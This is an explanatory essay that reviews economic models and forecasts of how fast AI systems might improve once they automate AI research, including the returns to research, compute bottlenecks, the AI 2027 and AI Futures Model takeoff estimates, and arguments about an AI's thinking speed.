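Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. Eth and Davidson (2025) put the number at probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if expert-level AI took as much computing to run as today's models, one leading developer's chips could now sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

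That condition about the compute needed to run the AI matters because the first AI to match human researchers might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the compute needed to fall soon afterwards. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two.

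Every step in this story is a path step, because human researchers build the first system and each system then only has to build a slightly better one. The circularity objection therefore doesn't apply, but the story can still fail if new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

### A loop that speeds up or dies away

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling, because each doubling takes longer than the last.

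If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the total never passes eight months, however many doublings there are. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

Economists have a standard equation for this, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out for AI. Write $A$ for software efficiency and $L$ for the amount of research labour:

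$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher, $\lambda$ is at most 1 because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many copies the chips can run. That is computing power $C$ multiplied by software efficiency, so $L = CA$. Putting this into the equation gives

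$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With $C$ fixed, the rate of progress is proportional to efficiency raised to the power $1+\lambda-\beta$, the growth exponent. If the exponent is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The returns to software research, $r$, are a different quantity. They measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and in this model $r = \lambda/\beta$. Both $r$ and the growth exponent pass 1 at the same point, where $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, but otherwise they differ:

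$$\text{growth exponent} = 1 + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Ord uses $r$ for the exponent, whereas Eth and Davidson use it for the returns. Their examples leave out duplicated work, so $\lambda$ is 1. If $r$ is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If $r$ is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows in this second case, software still improves roughly thirtyfold in the first year.

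### How long the doublings take

Suppose that the first doubling takes three months. With a growth exponent of 1.2, each doubling takes $2^{-0.2}$, or about 0.87, of the time of the one before. The total is

$$3 + 2.6 + 2.3 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-0.87} \approx 23 \text{ months}$$

With an exponent of 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total time approaches six months. Ten doublings give roughly a thousandfold increase, the illustrative gap between AGI and ASI.

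| Growth exponent | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Sum of the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 26 days | 17 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 4 hours | 6 months | 6 months |

Efficiency cannot become infinite, as it does at the end of the series, because hardware limits what software can do. No program can do a top expert's work on a pocket calculator, for example, and $r$ must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Training also takes time, so a four-hour doubling is hard to believe.

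The exponent of 2 is also an extreme case. Since $\lambda$ can't exceed 1, the exponent reaches 2 only if $\beta$ is zero, which means ideas never get harder to find. An exponent of 1.2 needs an $r$ of just 1.25 if no work is duplicated. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the same $r$ gives an exponent of 1.12, and the series takes 38 months instead of 23. An estimate of $r$ alone can therefore show whether progress would accelerate, but not how fast.

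Eth and Davidson add that the supply of chips will grow, which they think makes an explosion even more likely. In this model, steady exponential growth in hardware can stop progress from slowing down, but it can't turn a fizzle into an explosion. If $r$ is below 1, software growth settles at $r/(1-r)$ times the growth rate of hardware. With $r$ at 0.7 and hardware growing 3.75-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, software would improve about 22-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow about 80-fold a year and take 19 months to rise a thousandfold. A takeoff of under two years is therefore possible without a software explosion, if AI can do all the research and nothing else slows it down.

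### Estimating the returns

Researchers can estimate $r$ by comparing the growth of a field's human workforce with the improvement in its software. Eth and Davidson rely most on an analysis of image recognition by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, which gives a central estimate of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch also estimates $r$ at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

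These figures mostly cover the efficiency of training. Eth and Davidson raise them because better prompting and fine-tuning add to the gains from training, and because new abilities can be worth more than more efficient versions of old ones. Each adjustment could double $r$, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' computing power was growing throughout the years the data cover, so some of the apparent return on labour may have been a return on chips. With that last correction, the range falls on both sides of the threshold instead of entirely above it.

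Ho and Whitfill (2025) repeated the exercise in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report that the paper's central estimates of $r$ for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if $r$ stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress after full automation would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

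But a count of papers is a poor measure of effort. Language models use an idea called residual connections that came from work on computer vision, and a count of papers on language misses it. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, which combines staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, computing at 1.3 and software efficiency at about 1.1. If computing counts for two-thirds of research input, then

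$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}(1.3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.85)} \approx 0.96$$

This estimate is slightly below 1, but it leaves out the outside research that OpenAI also learns from. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise $r$. Neither method is accurate enough to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

### How quick and how big

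Davidson and Tom Houlden later turned these estimates into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They then run many simulations with the number of chips fixed and four inputs drawn at random.

| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
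| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research, $r$, at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Doublings in pace when the number of parallel researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 factors of ten |

The first input relies partly on surveys. Five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden take software to be half of all progress, so the average implies a tenfold speed-up in software. Their economic model gives a similar figure, about 15, because having thirty times as many researchers multiplies the pace by $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, and having them think thirty times as fast multiplies it by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. They chose a lower middle value, 8, because weaker AI will probably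 have made the easiest improvements already.

They estimate the distance to the limits by first comparing a person's lifetime of learning, which takes about $10^{24}$ operations, with training the first fully automated researcher, which might take $10^{28}$. Matching human efficiency would therefore make training about 10,000 times more efficient. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond human efficiency because people see little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant things and can't share thoughts directly. This is the weakest input. The biggest past gain Epoch has found is about a hundredfold, over three years.

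Davidson and Houlden conclude that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into one year. A year of progress here means tenfold growth in effective compute, so three years' progress is the thousandfold rise used above. They give about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in one year, a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months, and a 10% chance of ten years' progress within four months. Thirty years' progress in one year would require either room for software to improve by about thirty orders of magnitude or a major change of paradigm.

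At the middle values, most of the speed comes from the eightfold jump in pace when AI takes over the research. Software has recently doubled about every three months, by their measure, so it would then double every 11 days. Three years of overall progress is equivalent to six years of software progress, or 24 doublings, which would take nine months at that pace. Acceleration adds very little. The growth exponent is only 1.05, so the pace would double after twenty doublings of software, and $r$ falls below 1 before then. Growth is therefore typically fairly steady after the initial jump.

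A 32-fold speed-up, the top of the range, would produce the 24 doublings in about ten weeks even without further acceleration. Finishing them in a day would take a speed-up of about 2,200-fold. The simulation therefore supports a takeoff of months, but not one of hours.

Davidson's earlier model, published in 2023, gave about a 15% chance of a takeoff in under a year. It isn't directly comparable, because it also included growth in hardware and spending, and the period when AI can do only part of the research.

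### More copies or better ones

The growth equation describes a growing number of equally capable AI researchers. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and points out that nobody has yet modelled an actual explosion of intelligence. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive.

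More copies of an AI are not always a substitute for a better one. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Both Forethought studies count a gain in ability as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This keeps the equation simple, but nobody has good data on how many extra copies a given gain in ability is worth.

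*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency from capability. In its model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do. Greater efficiency gives more AI work per chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks left to humans. If AI could do nine-tenths of the tasks, a million more copies would still leave people to do the last tenth. The software explosion starts only once AI can do every task, so progress could be much slower before full automation than after it.

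### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The strongest objection is that AI researchers find out what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and no extra chips might be unable to test most of their ideas. Training data could also run short, though Chan and colleagues note that in AI research, systems can test their own changes quickly.

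*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that a scarce input becomes a bottleneck only if other inputs can't make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing, and research can keep speeding up. If it is below 1, the shortage limits the pace of research however much labour is added.

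An elasticity of exactly 1 is an intermediate case, with no ceiling but lower returns to labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing contributes about two-thirds of research input, which leaves a third for labour. All their estimates of $r$ then shrink to a third, and even 1.9 becomes about 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of 1, though they give labour a weight of a half rather than a third. Their middle value stays above 1 largely because they first double $r$ to allow for gains in ability. Without that doubling, it would be about 0.6 if their other adjustments stayed in proportion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much it helps to make AI researchers smarter, compared with adding more of them.

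In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace staff with computing, it will buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages.

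In the baseline version, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2.58, so each can easily replace the other. The other version assumes that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, and its estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help in this version, because laboratories also use them to make the leading models bigger.

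The answers differ because they use different measures of the price of computing. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on those experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

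The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also unreliable, because it drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently, and 0.89 is too close to 1 to show whether there is a ceiling.

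### Replies to the compute objection

One reply is that small experiments may be enough. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI researchers could make such predictions generally, they would rarely need large tests. But a fixed thousandfold reduction in compute per experiment would raise the number of useful experiments only once. To keep progress accelerating under the second version, the AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

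Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) notes that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is good evidence against a strict dependence on large experiments. It is weaker evidence that more research labour could sustain progress without more computing power, because total computing power grew enormously over the same period.

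He also examines the ceilings that economists' estimates imply. Epoch had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. If labour and computing matter equally today, software progress could then never be more than about six times faster than now, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. The ceiling depends heavily on that assumption of equal shares. In the formula Davidson uses, if computing's share is $\alpha$ and the elasticity is $\sigma$, the ceiling is

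$$\alpha^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Elasticity | Ceiling if computing's share is one half | Ceiling if it is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.87 | 100 times | 15 times |

Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and doubts even one below 30. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the code, while a factory has few comparable opportunities. The manufacturing studies also cover only small changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, typically about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. And the studies vary the number of workers without measuring the effect of replacing average workers with brilliant ones.

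These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but we can't derive a better one from them. Davidson's preferred range, an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, is based on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers. At the bottom of that range, Ho and Whitfill's estimated two-thirds share gives a ceiling of only 8. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing chips.

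A low ceiling would lengthen the takeoff, but it could still be fast. At six times the normal pace of software progress, the 24 doublings in three years' progress would take one year. At three times the normal pace, they would take two years, or longer if ideas became harder to find.

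## A dated sequence of milestones: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden forecast how much software might improve in a year, but not what an AI could do at each point. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes what AIs can do and when. In the story, an American company has an AI that outperforms its best programmers in March 2027 and a superintelligence that December. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain how they estimated the time between those two points. Their median is about a year, slightly longer than the story's nine months.

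### Dividing human years by a multiplier

The forecast has four milestones.

- A superhuman coder does any programming task in AI research as well as the company's best programmer, in a thirtieth of the time. The company can run thirty copies for each of its human researchers on 5% of its computing power.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for the whole job of research, including deciding what to try.
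- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead again, by twice the distance between the company's median researcher and its best.
- An ASI outdoes the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice as much as that professional outdoes the median one.

An AGI would probably arrive somewhere between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to close it without AI help or extra chips. They then divide that time by the research multiplier, which is how many times faster software research goes with the AI than without it.

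| Gap | Time for humans alone (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Simulated time (80% interval) | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 15% chance of no time; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | Human scientists directing AI coders |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) | AI researchers as good as the best human, and 30 times faster |
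| Superintelligent researcher to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) | Superintelligent AI researchers |

The system at each milestone builds the next one, so the circularity objection doesn't apply. Crossing the last gap does require an AI that is already superintelligent at AI research, but the earlier steps will have produced one by then. Anyone who already counts that AI as a superintelligence can end the takeoff there.

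Dividing 19 years by 25 gives about nine months, yet the simulated median is under four, because the multiplier rises on the way. If it grows exponentially from $m_0$ to $m_1$ as the research advances, a gap that would take humans $H$ years takes

$$T = \frac{H}{m_0}\cdot\frac{1 - m_0/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

For 19 years and a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250, this comes to 0.30 years. For 95 years and a multiplier that rises from 250 to 2,000, it comes to 0.16 years. Both results match the published medians.

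### Where the human years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 years by assuming that each doubling of all the research done so far improves the AI by a fixed factor. They count about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, up to the point where an AI matches the company's median researcher. They guess that humans would need 5 more years to get from there to the superhuman researcher, which raises the total by half, to 15. The next gap, to the superintelligent researcher, is twice as large, so the total has to rise by half twice more, to about 34, which takes another 19 years.

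Changing the 5-year guess to 1 year makes the same calculation give 2.3 years, and changing it to 25 years gives about 390, which are almost exactly the ends of the published interval. The fast end therefore depends on one judgement, that human researchers might need only a year to turn a median AI researcher into one that matches the best human. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland says these human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

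The same guess implies that the returns to software research, $r$, are about 4. Davidson and Houlden's middle value is 1.2, and their whole range is below 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most estimates of $r$ measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old performance, and so leave out abilities that the old algorithms would never have reached. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. That is a good reason to think the usual estimates are too low, but it doesn't show that $r$ is about 4.

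### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make coding about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to interpret them. They get the fivefold speedup by multiplying several smaller gains. For example, a company could temporarily give all its chips to its most important project, since that team would no longer leave them idle while writing code.

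The same method gives a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher. AI 2027 rejects this as too high and turns to surveys, which gave 26 and 24. In the estimate of 26, researchers work thirty times as fast but have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, so they gain only about sevenfold. Having thirty times as many workers multiplies that gain by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by another 2.5. The estimate then roughly halves the result because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots.

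AI 2027 bases its estimate for the superintelligent researcher on a survey of eight of its authors' friends who work or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company would move 3.25 times faster if all its researchers judged experiments as well as its best researcher rather than its median one. Two further steps of that size raise the speedup from 25 times to about 250. Nobody has observed a researcher two steps above the best human, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond anything the respondents have seen. AI 2027 argues that human talent shows no sign of levelling off at the top, but calls its reasoning about the ceiling highly speculative.

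### The fast end of the ranges

At the low ends of the forecast's human-only intervals, going from superhuman researcher to ASI would take a little over five weeks. The first stage takes 2.3 years of human research, or about 34 days at a multiplier of 25. The second takes 2.4 years, or about three and a half days at a multiplier of 250. The total would be shorter if the multiplier rose along the way. The simulation's own low ends are about two weeks for the first stage and four days for the second.

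Weeks are therefore within these ranges, but only at the low end. Each value has only a 10% chance of being below its low end, and it is less likely that both are. That chance would be 1% if the two values were independent, but it is probably higher because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 95 years partly from the 19. The low end for the whole period from superhuman coder to ASI is about three months, with ASI in June 2027.

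These intervals are also calculated as if the multipliers were certain, which the authors list as a limitation. One of their surveys gave a 90% range of 8 to 139 for the superhuman researcher's multiplier. A multiplier of 8 would lengthen the 34 days to three and a half months, and a multiplier of 139 would shorten them to six days.

The division can also give a time shorter than a single training run. To become an ASI in four days, an AI would have to improve without a large training run, or have already found a way to make such runs far shorter. The same problem applies to a forecast of superintelligence in a single day, written in reply to the AI Futures Project's modelling.

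### Steps that AI can't speed up

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, an essay published later in April 2025, makes the main criticism of the forecast. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, any part of a process that can't go faster limits the speed of the whole. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, from the discussion that followed, gives an example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is little better than people at ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster, far below the 250 or 2,000 times in the forecast.

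Physical work is the obvious candidate for the slow part. People have to reserve time on clusters that often belong to other companies, lay cables, test the machines under load and replace processors that fail during a run. Much of this matters less for a forecast that assumes no new chips, since technicians have already wired up the machines. But hardware would still fail, and each repair would have to wait for a person until robots can do the work.

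Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the speed of progress doesn't depend only on how fast each present task gets done. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI couldn't make it any faster, AI could still more than double the speed of progress by choosing much better experiments. Another reply is that an AI no better than people at the ten stubborn activities could still do them thirty times as fast, which would raise the limit on the speedup from 100 times to 3,000. This works for reading, writing and planning, but not for waiting on a technician or a chip. In the comments under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Kokotajlo added that the analysis already allows for these bottlenecks, though with a lot of uncertainty. He agreed with the essay that people who forecast by imagining a plan tend to underestimate delays.

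In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic admitted misunderstanding parts of the model, especially what a superhuman AI researcher is. The critic still found the highest multipliers hard to accept, but said this might be a failure of intuition.

Limiting the multiplier to 100 would slow the last step much more than the one before it. Using the median estimates of how long humans alone would take, the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher would still take about four months, because the multiplier would be below 100 for most of that time. The next step, to ASI, would take nearly a year instead of two months. Using the low ends of the ranges, the two steps together would still take only about three weeks. Amdahl's law therefore weakens the case for the median forecast more than it weakens the case that a takeoff of weeks is possible.

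Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a later essay by the same critic, works out what the highest speeds would require. The story ends with research going about 2,500 times faster. The AI could reach that speed by combining four improvements, each of which would be remarkable on its own: choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and making each one 25 times smaller.

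The essay also objects that this pace leaves no time to learn from the world. Waymo, the self-driving car company, didn't discover that its cars would honk at one another all night in a crowded car park until it had rented one. An ASI has to be much better than people at business and biology as well as at AI research, but the AI in the story has hardly any chance to run a business or consult biologists. Kokotajlo and Lifland think most of the skill will carry over. They treat extending the AI's ability from AI research to every cognitive task as only half as large a step as going from superhuman to superintelligent researcher. The lack of real-world experience is a serious weakness in the story if an ASI has to be superior at everything, but less of one if the takeoff ends with superhuman AI research.

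### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the forecast in December 2025 with a larger model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model allows for growth in computing power and separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It starts from an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole programming staff but needn't be thirty times faster than they are.

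The group had also found mistakes in its earlier forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. That forecast assumed that an AI which doubled the speed of research would permanently double the rate of progress, even as good ideas became harder to find. It also contained a bug that exaggerated the help from weaker AI. Fixing these mistakes and making other changes moved the date three to five years later. Lifland told AXRP that the first mistake doesn't affect the takeoff calculation, because that calculation compares humans and AI working on the same problem at the same stage.

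In the new model, the fastest takeoffs usually come from research taste. Lifland says that even unlimited coding labour would speed up software research only about fifteenfold, because the company would still have the same chips for experiments and the same judgement about which to run. Better taste gets more out of every experiment. Suppose that each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste enough to multiply research effort by $10^{m}$, and that achieving the gain takes $10^{\beta}$ times as much accumulated research. Progress then accelerates through taste alone if

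$$m > \beta$$

The older forecast implied that each doubling of the research multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. If the first doubling takes three months, six doublings take about nine months at the old ratio and two and a half years at the new one. Six doublings take the multiplier most of the way from 25 to 2,000. Growth in computing power and better coding make the new model's takeoffs faster than this comparison suggests.

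Most of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group based the estimate on how fast AI has passed through the human range at other tasks, which is better evidence than the guess it replaced but still indirect. Lifland considers this rate the most important number for a fast takeoff and says hardly anyone has studied it publicly.

A fast takeoff is still well within the model's range. In 38% of its simulations, taste alone makes each doubling quicker than the last, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in the older forecast. The model also gives a 38% chance that going from superhuman coder to ASI will be as quick as the older forecast's median of about a year. The group says the fastest of these takeoffs go from superhuman researcher to ASI in months.

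With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that ASI arrives within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. His own estimates are higher, 30% and 60%, because he thinks AI would also speed up the design and production of hardware, and that laboratories with plenty of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

Kokotajlo also expects somewhat faster takeoffs than the model does. In the model's simulations, takeoff tends to be fast when the automated coder arrives early, but he suspects that a late arrival could lead to an extremely fast takeoff. The world would have far more chips by then, and the first methods to reach the threshold would probably waste most of their computing power. Human-level researchers could exploit this hardware overhang by making those methods less wasteful.

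The group's 2026 update mainly concerns when the takeoff might start. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster progress on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought that the horizon was doubling every four months, and that an AI able to do year-long tasks with 80% reliability could replace the programmers, whereas he had previously required three-year tasks. Both men also brought forward their dates for an AI that matches top experts at almost everything, again by about a year and a half, so the forecast gap between the two milestones hardly changed.

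In the August interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten years, perhaps a bit more. He still gave 2032 for the automated coder, so the recording probably predates the April update. He thinks the automated coder could arrive much later, because he expects growth in chips and research staff to slow sharply in the 2030s.

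Lifland warns against estimating the length of a takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. His median dates for the automated coder and for the AI that matches top experts were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. The figures differ because the possible delays have long tails, which push the later median date back by more than the typical gap.

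### A model in which humans always do something

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption about bottlenecks. It has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and its AI never automates the last part of research. If $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do, human labour $L$ concentrates on the rest, and software efficiency $S$ grows at the rate

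$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $C$ is computing power, $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ measure how much labour and computing contribute, and $\beta$ again measures how quickly improvements get harder. The fraction $1/(1-f)$ comes from Amdahl's law, so at 99% automation each human's work goes a hundred times further. But $\alpha$ is small, about 0.2 in the middle of the assumed range, so research becomes only about 2.6 times faster. At the top of the range, it becomes five times faster.

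In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research during 2032. By 2035, most simulations have software at least a thousand times more efficient, largely because computing power keeps growing. METR therefore expects extremely powerful AI within a decade even if humans are always a bottleneck. Software progress in this model speeds up but stays slower than exponential, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

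Thomas Kwa's model can't rule out a fast takeoff, because it leaves out superhuman research taste, which drives fast takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. He presents it as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how long reaching ASI will take after that. He guesses that developers with infinite computing power would still need days to weeks to reach ASI.

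## Superintelligence in a single day: thinking speed and the length of one improvement cycle

Kwa's guess of days to weeks assumes infinite computing power. A 2026 forum comment on the AI Futures Project's forecasts gives a median of only one day for going from a reliable automated coder to ASI. The comment is informal and isn't based on a model, but it includes most of the reasons for expecting a takeoff within hours.

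Both milestones come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI may start the day as only an excellent programmer, so it would also have to become a good researcher that same day. If unlimited coding labour sped up progress fifteenfold, as Lifland expects, the first day would bring two weeks of ordinary progress, an efficiency gain of perhaps 5% to 8%.

### The case for a day

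The commenter's main reason, which Yudkowsky also gave, is that processors run at 3 billion cycles a second and neurons at a thousand at most. The commenter argues that with enough processors, an AI could think a million times faster than a person and get through a year of thought in about 30 seconds. An AI that thought like Einstein at that speed would effectively be an ASI.

AIs can also communicate much faster than people. An ordinary network cable carries a billion bits a second, while a person talking or typing produces fewer than 100. The cable could transmit a year of non-stop talking in about three seconds.

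The forecast doesn't depend on the AI starting at the full millionfold speed. If the first AI works a hundred times faster than people, the commenter says, it can do a month of human work in ten hours. That estimate is cautious, since ten hours at that speed equals a thousand hours of human work, or about six months of full-time work. The AI would spend those ten hours on easy gains. It could speed up the low-level code that runs on its chips, as the commenter says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has already done. It could improve its scaffold, the program around a model that lets it plan and use tools, or write itself a guide to thinking efficiently. It might also find a way to skip some of the computation that today's models do for every word, since even a trivial thought has to pass through all of a model's layers.

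The commenter says these arguments could justify a takeoff of a month or less. Shortening that to a day requires something more, such as an AI that reads a thousand times faster than people, or one that early on finds a major breakthrough in the records of old experiments. The commenter adds that a one-day takeoff is possible only if pure reasoning is enough for drastic improvements and self-improvement needs less computing power than the AI Futures Project assumes.

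The Einstein example has its own problem, because an AGI that thought a million times faster than people from the start would already be an ASI, leaving no takeoff to explain. If the AGI starts out slower, a full account has to include how it gains the extra speed during the day.

### Clock speed and thinking speed

A processor's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but a neural network can't do anything useful in one tick. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, adds up the delays on an A100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. Reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical language model does some 200 of these in a row to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. The time per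 token is therefore

$$200 \times 100\ \mu\text{s} = 20\ \text{ms}$$

or about 50 tokens a second, which Erdil notes is not far from human reading speed. Each token takes about 20 million ticks of the clock.

The chip can work on many separate requests during those 20 milliseconds, which is why a company can run so many copies of a model. A single train of thought can't use that spare capacity, because each token depends on the ones before it.

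One could reply that a neuron's firing isn't a thought either, so the fair comparison is between one step in the brain and one step in the network. On Erdil's figures, a model with 100 layers gets through a layer in 0.2 milliseconds. That is five times faster than a neuron that fires a thousand times a second and fifty times faster than one that fires a hundred times a second, but both ratios are far below a million. The gap in writing speed is similar. A commenter on the essay estimated that a fast typist writes about one word a second and a language model about twenty. Computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying large numbers, so speed at arithmetic is a poor guide to speed at writing.

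The first AI to match people at a task may be slower than they are. In 1997 a chess program on a home computer could play as well as the top humans only if it had far more time per move. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match Kasparov at normal speed.

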